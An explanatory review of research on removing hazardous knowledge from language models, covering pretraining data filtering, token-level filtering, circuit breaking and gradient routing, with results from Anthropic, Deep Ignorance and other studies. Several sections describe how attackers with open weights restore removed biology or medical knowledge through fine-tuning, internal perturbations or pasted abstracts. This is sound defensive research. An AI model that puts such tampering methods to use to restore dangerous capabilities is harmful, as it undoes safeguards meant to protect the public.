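Proud and Fram say that open-weight models aren't yet dangerous enough to make removal from the weights critical, and they want better methods ready before they are. They plan to try deeper edits followed by repair, in which the damaged model relearns benign behaviour from a teacher trained on filtered data. They also want to target the links between the steps of a dangerous task, which may be less entangled with legitimate work than the individual facts are. Their third proposal is gradient routing, which would avoid the search for scattered knowledge. However, the developer would have to choose the subject before training, which would lose the main convenience of unlearning.

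## Leaving dangerous documents out of pretraining

Data filtering also forces developers to choose the unwanted subject before training. But most unlearning methods failed because attackers could uncover knowledge that was still in the model. If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker must teach it that material from scratch. Two research groups tested this in August 2025 by training models with and without text related to weapons of mass destruction. Both removed whole documents, whereas Rathi and Radford also filter single tokens.

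Finding the dangerous documents is the hard part. Pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, mostly unlabelled, so the filter has to be accurate and use little compute per document. If it misses too many dangerous documents, the model learns the subject anyway, but an overly broad filter also keeps the model from learning harmless science.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They wanted to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They tried six classification methods, which fall into five families:

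| Classifier | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, checks the document against written rules on what counts as harmful | Very high |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well two models predict the text, one of them specialised in harmful CBRN material | Very high |
| Fine-tuned | A small language model learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text | Moderate |
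| FastText | A simple program learns which words and word pairs indicate harm | Low |
| Named entities | Measures how densely the text mentions terms from a list of worrying names | Lowest |

They had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of the same model without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a weapons-related benchmark.

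They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The prompted large model scored highest (0.96), followed by the fine-tuned small model (0.94). Chen and colleagues used the small model on the whole pretraining collection because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over it would have cost too much.

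Despite its F1 of 0.94, the classifier could flag many harmless documents in real training data, where harmful documents are probably much rarer than in the test set. Suppose half the test documents were harmful and precision and recall were both 0.94. The classifier would then wrongly flag 6 percent of harmless documents. At the same rates, in a million real documents, 1,000 of them harmful, it would catch 940 of the harmful ones and flag about 60,000 harmless ones. Developers can reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold, the score above which they remove a document, but they will then miss more of the harmful text.

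Chen and colleagues also read samples of the documents the classifier had flagged and found the kind of information they wanted to remove. This is some evidence that the classifier didn't flag many harmless documents, but it doesn't show how many dangerous ones it missed.

### Anthropic's paired models

The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. Because filtering shrinks a dataset, they drew the filtered data from a larger initial pool, so that other text replaced what they had removed and both models trained on the same number of examples.

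They measured harmful knowledge by accuracy on WMDP's four-choice questions, and counted only the part above the 25 percent expected from guessing:

relative score = (accuracy with filtering − 25) / (accuracy without filtering − 25)

At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent (each ±0.4 points). The relative score is 5.8/8.7, or about 0.67, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. There was no significant drop on MMLU as a whole, MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, mathematics, code or general prose. The chemistry and biology questions were the most sensitive to overly aggressive filtering, and the mathematics results were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

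The effect is real but modest. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove, and the filtered model kept two thirds of that advantage. Chen and colleagues also appear to have chosen the threshold using results from these same tests, which would make the trade-off look slightly better than it would on new tests.

The experiment's most useful lesson may be that a classifier's high score on synthetic documents doesn't guarantee a good filter. Chen and colleagues tried adding the prompted large model as a second check on the small model's decisions. Although the large model had the best F1 on synthetic documents, filtering this way slightly raised accuracy on the harmful questions compared with no filtering. The researchers suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too subtle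 to specify in a prompt and easier to learn from labelled examples. Adding the list of named entities made no consistent difference. The only convincing check on a filter was to train a model on the filtered data.

They did not test whether fine-tuning, or information in the prompt, would bring the knowledge back.

### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested both in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They filtered biology related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data, then tried hard to restore that knowledge to the models. The team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

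The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of about 6,000 terms that are common in papers on dangerous biology and rare elsewhere. A language model extracted the terms from 24,453 documents in WMDP's forget set. A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the training data. This check is an ordinary text search, so it needs no neural network and is easy to spread over many machines.

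The second stage is a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It checks only the documents that the blocklist has caught. A public health notice about covering coughs might contain blocked terms such as "pathogens", and the classifier should label it harmless. Filtering more than 400 million documents took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and the classifier used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a model.

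Training also had two stages. The models first read 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens with a higher share of instructional and specialist material, a stage known as annealing. O'Brien and colleagues trained a baseline on everything and compared two main levels of filtering:

| | Removed from the first 500 billion tokens | Removed from the last 50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 8.42% of documents (blocklist only) | 9.36% of documents (blocklist only) |
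| Weak filter | 8.42% of documents (blocklist only) | 4.96% of documents (blocklist, then classifier) |

The classifier cleared almost half of the annealing documents that the blocklist had caught, so the blocklist alone probably removes a lot of harmless text. But for both filtered models, the blocklist was the only filter on the first 500 billion tokens, so the results reflect a crude keyword filter more than the full pipeline.

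All the models had the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, and all trained on 550 billion tokens. That is about 80 tokens per parameter, four times as many as the compute-optimal rule prescribes. To reach the same total, the filtered models trained for slightly more than one full pass over their smaller dataset. For the weak filter, the researchers also replaced the removed annealing documents with ones that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Since the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the baseline, any difference should come from the content of their training data.

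### What the filtered models knew

A model can beat the 25 percent expected from random guessing on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46 percent accuracy, which is more than either of the Anthropic models scored on the WMDP questions it was given. Filtering biology out of the pretraining data won't remove a model's ability to use such shortcuts.

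To deal with this, the researchers made a set of 868 questions by dropping every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a "cloze" test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the choices side by side. They measured how probable the model found each answer on its own, corrected for length, and took the most probable one as its reply.

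The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze test and scored below the baseline on the multiple-choice questions. Their general abilities barely changed, as measured by MMLU without its biology topics and by three tests of common sense and reading. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* reports that the strong filter lowered MMLU slightly, while the weak filter did no notable damage. This surprised the researchers, who had removed nearly a tenth of the data, and they came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

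That conclusion may be too generous, because they didn't test the knowledge that filtering was most likely to harm. They measured harmless biology with high-school and college questions, and left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions, which overlap too much with WMDP. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to remove all such knowledge, but a doctor or vaccine researcher would want to know how much ordinary virology the filtering also removed.

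The blocklist was also well matched to the test, because its terms came from the same body of papers as the exam questions. Real developers might lack this advantage, and those worried about a less clearly defined danger would have to guess what to look for.

### Comparison with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which earlier work had found to be the post-training method most resistant to tampering. Circuit breaking resembles RMU but has no fixed target. It trains LoRA adapters at several layers to make the model's representations of forget text perpendicular to the original ones, which should scramble the information they carried, while keeping its representations of retain text the same. A second version adds latent adversarial training, in which an automated procedure disturbs the model's internal representations in whatever way best brings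 out the unwanted answers, and the model learns to suppress those answers anyway.

Circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well as long as nobody changed the weights. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and held up better when the prompt included 16 sample questions with answers. Filtering did slightly better on the cloze test and did better on average against an optimised prompt prefix. If attackers could only send prompts, these results would give a developer little reason to pay for a new pretraining run.

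### Ten thousand steps of retraining

The difference appeared when the researchers retrained the models. In the main attack, they fine-tuned each model on the WMDP collection of biology papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They did this four times per model, and each run took about 17 hours on two H200 processors.

The models with circuit breaking returned to the baseline's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models improved too, but were still noticeably below the baseline at the end. O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant as earlier safeguards, which attackers could usually undo within a few hundred steps.

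They call a model tamper-resistant if it stays below the baseline after the attack. This is a fairly weak standard, since a model could regain most of the missing knowledge and still pass. EleutherAI claims only "resistance", not "robustness", and doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. But in a University of Oxford press release, Stephen Casper, one of the paper's two lead authors, says that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the result, because the filtered models did acquire some of the knowledge during the attack.

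Another experiment gives cleaner evidence that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models, not hidden. The researchers fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia text, which should teach almost nothing about dangerous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, so the models it was applied to must have had the knowledge all along, as Deeb and Roger found with unlearning. The filtered models' scores did not change, as we'd expect if they had never learned the answers.

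Adding an optimised disturbance to the filtered model's internal representations was a surprisingly effective attack. It raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test. The researchers suspect that it triggered general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which seems plausible given how easy the exam is to game.

The main attack was small, using about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, and guess that collecting it could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. That guess is shaky because they base it on the cost of WMDP, which includes writing the exam as well as collecting papers.

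### Information supplied in the context

A model trained on filtered data can still use facts it never learned in training if a user pastes a paper containing them into the prompt, or if the model finds such a paper with a search tool.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them from the abstracts of biology papers in the forget set, with instructions to make them hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models were close to guessing without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the baseline when it was in the prompt.

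This test was easy because the one paragraph supplied always contained the answer. A real project would involve finding the right sources, noticing where they conflict and combining many steps, and a model without the background knowledge might do all of that worse. EleutherAI suggests that the small remaining gap arose because the best answers combine stored knowledge with information in the prompt. It's unclear whether that gap would grow on harder tasks or shrink as models get better at research.

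The paper played down the danger in a footnote, arguing that an attacker with a search tool could read the results without the model's help. Kyle O'Brien, its other lead author, has since changed his mind. In an autumn post, O'Brien (2026) writes that the argument relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. He knows how to code, yet he gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Similarly, someone who could read a virology paper unaided might still get much further with an agent that reads it too.

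A commenter in the same discussion made a related objection that a clever enough model could work out the missing knowledge from general chemistry and physics. The only way to prevent this would be to remove the general science as well or make the model worse at reasoning. The 6.9-billion-parameter models showed little sign of working out what had been removed, but they were weak even for their size and had not been trained as assistants or agents, so they are a poor guide to what stronger models could reconstruct.

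### Combining defences

O'Brien and colleagues respond to these weaknesses by combining defences. Circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes dangerous biology wherever the text comes from, so models with it did badly on the new questions even when given the abstract. Adding it to a filtered model also made the model more resistant to prompts with sample answers and to disturbances of its internal representations, but made little difference on the other tests.

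None of the models, including those with the combination, withstood the attack when the researchers fine-tuned them and also supplied the abstracts. Fine-tuning can disable circuit breaking, and the model can then use the abstract normally. For open-weight models, circuit breaking therefore protects mainly against people who can't or won't fine-tune the model.

The combination makes more sense for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer controls fine-tuning and can monitor requests. The model's ability to use supplied information could even be helpful in that setting. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use papers. This would provide access control similar to what Roland and colleagues propose, without a separate version of the model for each group of users.

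The researchers also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the forget documents with errors, subtle in one version and drastic in another, and mixed the results into the annealing data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the exam.

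Filtering may also work better for some dangers than for others. Earlier studies removed toxic text from pretraining and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues think that precise facts, which appear in few documents, are easier to keep out than general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether filtering would work for skills such as hacking, which draw on both specialised facts and general programming ability.

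O'Brien now worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering. He says filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and that aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models improve. He says developers need new methods that stop a model from learning the material later or reasoning about it in context.

### What developers disclose

The Deep Ignorance models are public and unusually well documented. The researchers also released their filtering code and reported how much data they removed, but they withheld the filtered pretraining data as a precaution.

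Commercial developers had disclosed much less by the time of the study. O'Brien and colleagues cite statements from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic about filtering harmful content from pretraining data, including one in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. None of these documents explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result.

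EleutherAI makes the same complaint about the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI did publish a separate test of how dangerous the model could become, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025). Researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology (with web browsing) and in cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. This is useful evidence about whether to release gpt-oss, but it doesn't show how much the filtering contributed, because the researchers didn't compare the model with an unfiltered version.

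Such evidence is needed more now that some developers cite filtering as a reason they can release weights safely. The UK AI Security Institute notes this in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), which found that filtering was effective in protein models but might not withstand fine-tuning.

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and planned to publish the weights by November 4. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company kept general coding skills but removed cyber-related data from the pretraining text and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn by trial and error.

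Moonshot compared the model with a similar version made without these measures. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the filtered model scored 81.0 percent and the other version 90.5 percent, so filtered model's failure rate was twice as high. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from filtering the text and how much from removing the reinforcement learning tasks, and AsiaOne doesn't report how much data Moonshot removed. The filtered model still beat Moonshot's previous model on the test, so an attacker who switched to the new one would gain hacking ability.

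## Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents

Document filters keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence on it concerns the unwanted subject. Consider an invented paragraph from a travel blog:

> The ferry was two hours late, so we played cards on the quay. Dad had cut his foot on the rocks, and a nurse in the queue told him to take doxycycline because seawater wounds can carry Vibrio. By sunset we were eating grilled squid.

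Eight of the 45 words, from "take" to "Vibrio", contain medical knowledge. A document filter can either discard the whole paragraph, including the harmless text about the ferry and the squid, or keep it and let the model learn which bacteria to expect in a seawater wound. A token filter can remove only those eight words.

Rathi and Radford found that such mixtures are common in FineWeb-Edu, the educational web pages they train their models on. About 77 percent of the documents contain at least one medical token, but only 37 percent are more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier flags 18 percent of documents, and only about half the tokens in those are medical. Filtering whole documents therefore removes roughly one non-medical token for every medical one, and leaves some medical text in many of the documents it keeps.

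A model can learn a surprising amount from fragments of text. In 2019 Radford and others trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English web pages and found that it had learned basic French from short French phrases on some of the pages.

### Masking and removal

Rathi and Radford try two ways of dropping a flagged token. Loss masking leaves the text as it is but gives the model no training signal for predicting the flagged tokens:

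loss = −Σ m_t × ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

Here m_t is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The blog paragraph would not train the model to predict "doxycycline" or "Vibrio". The model would still use both words as context for later words, so training could shape how it represents them internally.

Removal also masks the loss, but first replaces each flagged token with a placeholder for hidden text. This keeps the medical words out of the model's input, but leaves gaps in the sentences it trains on.

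### Labelling the tokens

People can label a document as medical fairly easily, but labelling millions of single tokens by hand isn't practical. Rathi and Radford get their labels from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a language model's internal representation of each token as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Many of these features respond to a recognisable subject, such as medicines or legal terms.

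They used a public autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the description was medical. After they discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly, 600 medical features remained.

A token counts as medical if at least two of the 600 features respond to it at four or more standard deviations above their average. One feature isn't enough because some are poorly described, and some general health features also respond to ordinary biochemistry. The label then spreads to any neighbouring token that at least one of the 600 features responds to at all, and this repeats until no more tokens qualify. This lets the label cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter". Rathi and Radford chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at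 the results, and the labels still contain visible mistakes.

### Distilling a cheap classifier

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole pretraining collection would take too much compute, so the researchers used the autoencoder only to label training examples for a much smaller classifier. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

The classifier contains two small language models, one reading the text from left to right and the other from right to left. For each token, a linear probe (a weighted sum with a cut-off) combines their representations and classifies the token as medical or not. Reading in both directions helps because the words that show whether a "virus" infects people or computers may come after it. Half of the two small models' training text came from PubMed, a database of medical papers, which made them better at distinguishing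 medicine from related fields.

The final version has 224 million parameters in each direction and a probe trained on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reached an F1 of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, so an error that the autoencoder and the classifier share would not lower them.

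By the usual estimate, training the two small models took about an eighth as much compute as training the largest model in the study. The extra compute matters less for larger models, and running the classifier over the training data of a 70-billion-parameter model would add only about 0.2 percent to pretraining compute.

In Anthropic's experiment with document filters, the classifier with the best test score made a poor filter. Rathi and Radford checked for this problem by setting each of their token classifiers to flag 20 percent of tokens and training models on what remained. Their classifiers with better scores were also better filters.

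A public autoencoder may lack suitable features for a more specialised danger, so the researchers also tried giving every token the label that Claude Sonnet 4 had assigned to its whole sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these crude labels were only slightly worse as filters, although the difference grew with model size. Crude labels probably work because harmless words such as "ferry" appear in both medical and non-medical documents, so the classifier learns to ignore them.

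A token classifier was more accurate than its teacher, a smaller model with 13 million parameters that supplied the training labels, whereas the equivalent document classifier was less accurate than its teacher. The ability to learn from a weaker model matters for developers of the most advanced models, who may have no stronger model to do the labelling.

### The trade-off between medicine and biology

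A comparison at a single filtering threshold could favour either method, so Rathi and Radford varied the threshold to remove between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. They trained a 521-million-parameter model at each threshold and plotted its loss on medical text against its loss on biology text, the retained subject closest to medicine.

Each method produces one curve, and at every point token filtering raises biology loss less than document filtering does for the same rise in medical loss. The document classifier was not obviously weaker, since it had the higher F1 on its own task (0.941). Token filtering's advantage seems to come from removing smaller units of text, as the blog paragraph would suggest.

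Tests on the finished models gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions, and the ones trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. On the American medical licensing questions, token filtering removed more ability than document filtering.

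The models also answered common health questions in their own words, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer (the paper gives the factor as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another). Document filtering did less damage. One of the sample questions was how adults usually get botulism:

| Training data | Cause of botulism in the model's answer |
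|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Food contaminated with the bacterium that makes the toxin |
| Document filtering | Food poisoning from salmonella and other germs, or toxins from fungi |
| Token filtering, loss masking | Bullying, peer pressure and social media |
| Token filtering, removal | Cell division |

The document-filtered model associates botulism with food, a link it could have learned from the medical fragments on the pages its filter kept. The token-filtered models answer just as fluently but seem unable to identify what kind of thing botulism is.

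### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained their full range of models on each version of the data and found that both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on bigger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, a compute slowdown of more than 7,000. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30.

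Roland and colleagues saw the same widening gap in their own filtered models. They suspect the gap widens because small models improve mainly by learning general language structure. A larger model has already learned most of that structure, so more of its further improvement must come from learning the subject itself, which the filter has removed.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is probably less exact than the trend. The smallest unfiltered model in the series used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute, so the 7,000 figure appears to depend on extending the baseline's curve to models smaller than any in the series.

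The way loss was measured also tends to produce a high number. Non-medical tokens were removed from the medical test text, so the loss covers almost exactly the tokens that the filter kept the model from learning. The exam results and the botulism answers are better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

The 7,000-fold figure describes how inefficiently a model learns medicine from text with the medicine taken out. Even if the figure is exact, it does not mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much compute, because an attacker who has the weights would fine-tune the model on unfiltered medical papers.

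*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) shows how little data that can take. Its token-filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed only 0.23 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. That is about as much text as a few dozen articles, too little to teach anyone medicine. The model may mostly have learned the vocabulary and style of medical writing, so its loss could recover well before its ability to answer questions.

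In models of up to 521 million parameters, loss masking was about ten times less effective when it started 40 percent of the way through training than when it started at the beginning. A developer who filters only the last stage of pretraining would therefore lose most of the benefit.

Rathi and Radford think a developer could add the missing subject back fairly efficiently to make a second version for trusted users, while an attacker would still find this expensive. These two expectations are hard to reconcile for an open-weight model, because the attacker would start from the same weights as the developer. Any difference in cost would have to come from the developer's better data and larger budget.

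### Recovery compared with RMU

Rathi and Radford ran their own attack by fine-tuning each model on PubMed papers and counting the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss. For each model, they chose the training settings that reached that loss fastest, which makes the test harder for the defences to pass. For comparison, they applied RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations, to the unfiltered models.

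At 1.8 billion parameters, compared with RMU, recovery took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after token removal. Before the attack, RMU looked like the strongest method by far, with a medical loss about three times that of the token-removal model. Most of that advantage disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. This fits the earlier evidence that RMU hides knowledge while filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

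Loss masking is modestly better than document filtering, and removal accounts for most of the main result. Removal may be stronger because it also stops the model from forming useful representations of medical words as it processes them, so fine-tuning has less to build on. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

Document filtering did much worse here than in the Deep Ignorance experiments, where it was more than ten times as resistant as earlier safeguards. The experiments differ in subject, model size and measure of recovery, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But the choice of threshold probably explains part of the gap. Rathi and Radford set their threshold to balance missed documents against false alarms, while the Deep Ignorance blocklist was designed to miss as little as possible and so removed far more harmless text.

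As the models grew, the attack needed a smaller share of the original pretraining compute to restore the removed capability. This share fell faster for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's lead over RMU widened with scale. Roland and colleagues gave models of every size the same amount of fine-tuning text and found instead that larger filtered models resisted the attack better.

### Noisy labels

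Labels for a dangerous subject could be much worse than the ones for medicine. To simulate this, Rathi and Radford took the decisions of their best classifier, which already disagreed with the autoencoder on 11 percent of tokens, and flipped some of them at random. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the share of flipped labels is r, the new error rate is:

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

If a classifier has an accuracy of 0.89, flipping 10 percent of its labels raises its error rate from 11 to about 19 percent. The first few extra errors harmed the filter most, and later ones did progressively less harm. So a developer with a good classifier can gain a lot by improving it slightly.

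A developer with a poor classifier can lower the threshold and remove anything that might be medical. This removes nearly all of the medical text and a good deal of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what is left. In models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filters came closer to the desired combination of high medical loss and low general loss as the models grew. They also made the models worse at everything for a given amount of compute, so the developer has to train for longer to make up for the bad labels.

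Random labeling errors probably weaken a filter less than a real classifier's errors do. Flipping labels at random lets through a few words from every topic, usually without the rest of the sentence. A real classifier is more likely to consistently miss the same kind of passage, such as text that describes a procedure in everyday language, and the model could then learn that topic well.

### Teaching a model to refuse what it doesn't know

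The botulism answers show why a developer would still want to control how a filtered model handles medical questions. When a user asks about an illness, the model should refuse or admit ignorance rather than confidently make up an answer. Filtering might make this behavior harder to teach. In earlier work on offensive language, models that had seen less toxic text in pretraining were sometimes harder to train to respond well to such text.

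Rathi and Radford first checked whether filtered models can recognise medical text. They trained a linear probe on each model's internal representations to separate medical tokens from others. The probes did almost as well on filtered models as on the baseline, and the gap shrank as the models got larger.

They then fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, and tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered baseline, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The loss-masking model refused slightly fewer health questions than the baseline. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

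The proposed explanation is that refusal training requires the model to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. After filtering, medical words are unlike anything the model saw in training, so they are easy to recognise. But offensive text mostly uses ordinary words, and a model that has seen little of it has trouble identifying harmful uses of those words.

In a further test that supports this account, small token-filtered models with 61 million parameters were much worse than the baseline at telling papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. All medicine is similarly unfamiliar to them. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about infections while referring questions about strokes to a doctor.

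Someone with the weights could train the refusals away, as with any model. But the model would then give answers like the ones about botulism, so safety doesn't depend on the refusals alone.

### Beyond medicine and small models

All these results are for medicine, which may be unusually well suited to token filtering. Its large specialized vocabulary helps both the autoencoder and the classifier. Attack-grade hacking uses mostly the same code as ordinary programming, and the danger may depend on how the parts of a program fit together. A filter that classifies each token by subject could easily miss this. Medicine is also common in FineWeb-Edu, so the researchers had plenty of examples, but examples of a rare weapons-related technique might be scarce.

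A more basic difficulty is that the classifier identifies tokens that are about medicine, while the developer wants to remove the tokens that make the model better at it, and these can differ. If a filter cuts the eight medical words from the travel blog, a reader can still tell that a man cut his foot on the rocks and that a nurse told him to do something about it. A model learns very little medicine from one such paragraph, but a large model is trained on millions of them. Rathi and Radford suggest measuring directly how much each piece of text contributes to the unwanted ability and filtering on that, though they did not try it.

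*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from the harmless data left after filtering. It cites experiments in which models pieced together general facts from scattered hints in their training text. It adds that larger models might need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example.

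Rathi and Radford raise the same possibility for their own scaling result. Filtering had a greater effect on each larger model they tested, but the effect could shrink once models can learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of documents found with a search tool. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and could barely hold a conversation, so the experiments give little evidence about when that might happen.

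They expect filtering to remain useful even then, because a model that has to work out the missing medical knowledge step by step would leave more written reasoning for a monitoring system to inspect. That would help a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not one that has published the weights.

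## Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Any filter misses some of the text it should catch, and the model learns from what gets through. A filter that catches nearly all the hazardous text also discards a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter from the Deep Ignorance experiments that caught 98 percent of the hazardous biology documents, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were harmless.

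Gradient routing keeps the dangerous text in the training data, but text labelled as dangerous can change only weights that the developer will later delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and showed that the deletable weights also stored much of what the model learned from similar unlabelled text. This result is the main reason to prefer gradient routing to filtering the training data.

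### An example with two weights

In the forward pass of each training step, the model predicts the next token. In the backward pass, the training program computes the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Gradient routing sets some of these changes to zero, depending on the text's label. The forward pass stays the same, so all the weights contribute to a prediction even when training updates only some of them.

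A hypothetical model has a permanent weight A and a deletable weight B. On virology text, its output is A + B and the correct output is 1. Both weights start at zero, and each update adds half of the remaining error to every weight that is free to change.

| Batch | Error before the update | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, labelled | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Virology, labelled | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
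| Virology, label missing | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The third batch changes both weights because it isn't labeled as virology. But B has already removed most of the error, so A changes little. Deleting B then cuts the output from 1 to 0.125. A filter with the same labels would have dropped the first two batches. The model would then have learned everything from the third, and there would have been nothing to delete afterwards.

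The order of the batches matters in this example. If the unlabelled batch had come first, both weights would have risen to 0.5, and half the ability would have remained after deletion.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. They wanted it to do badly on stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They added neurons to some layers and routed selected tokens from the labelled tree stories to them. After training, they deleted these neurons and repaired the model with a few training steps on other stories. When some tree stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability on tree stories than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of them. When all the tree stories were labelled, filtering resisted retraining best. Gradient routing also made the model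 worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a cleaner version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In every transformer block, they reserve 64 of the MLP layer's 2,048 or 4,096 hidden units, depending on the model, and one of the 32 attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. The weights belonging to these are deletable, and nearly all the others are permanent. The training data falls into three groups:

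| Training text | Weights used in the forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as the forget domain | All | Deletable only |
| Confidently labelled as other text | Permanent only | Permanent only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

The second group trains the model to work without the deletable weights, so that its general abilities don't depend on them. The third group gets ordinary training and can be very large. In the Wikipedia experiment below, it contained 90 percent of the articles outside biology. After training, the developer sets the deletable weights to zero.

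The original method blocked gradients at the outputs of certain layers. This changed the gradients reaching earlier weights, and training on forget text still altered some weights that the developer would keep. SGTM computes every gradient normally and discards the unwanted ones just before updating the weights.

This makes a large difference to how much extra compute training takes. On Wikipedia, a model trained with the original method ended up about where a model trained with a simple filter had been after 20 percent of its run. One reader commenting on the forum post *Gradient Routing* was unsure whether such techniques could ever keep the extra compute below tenfold. SGTM used 5 or 6 percent extra compute in the Wikipedia experiment (the paper gives both figures).

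### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

For the first SGTM experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could hide any share of the Spanish labels and observe the effect.

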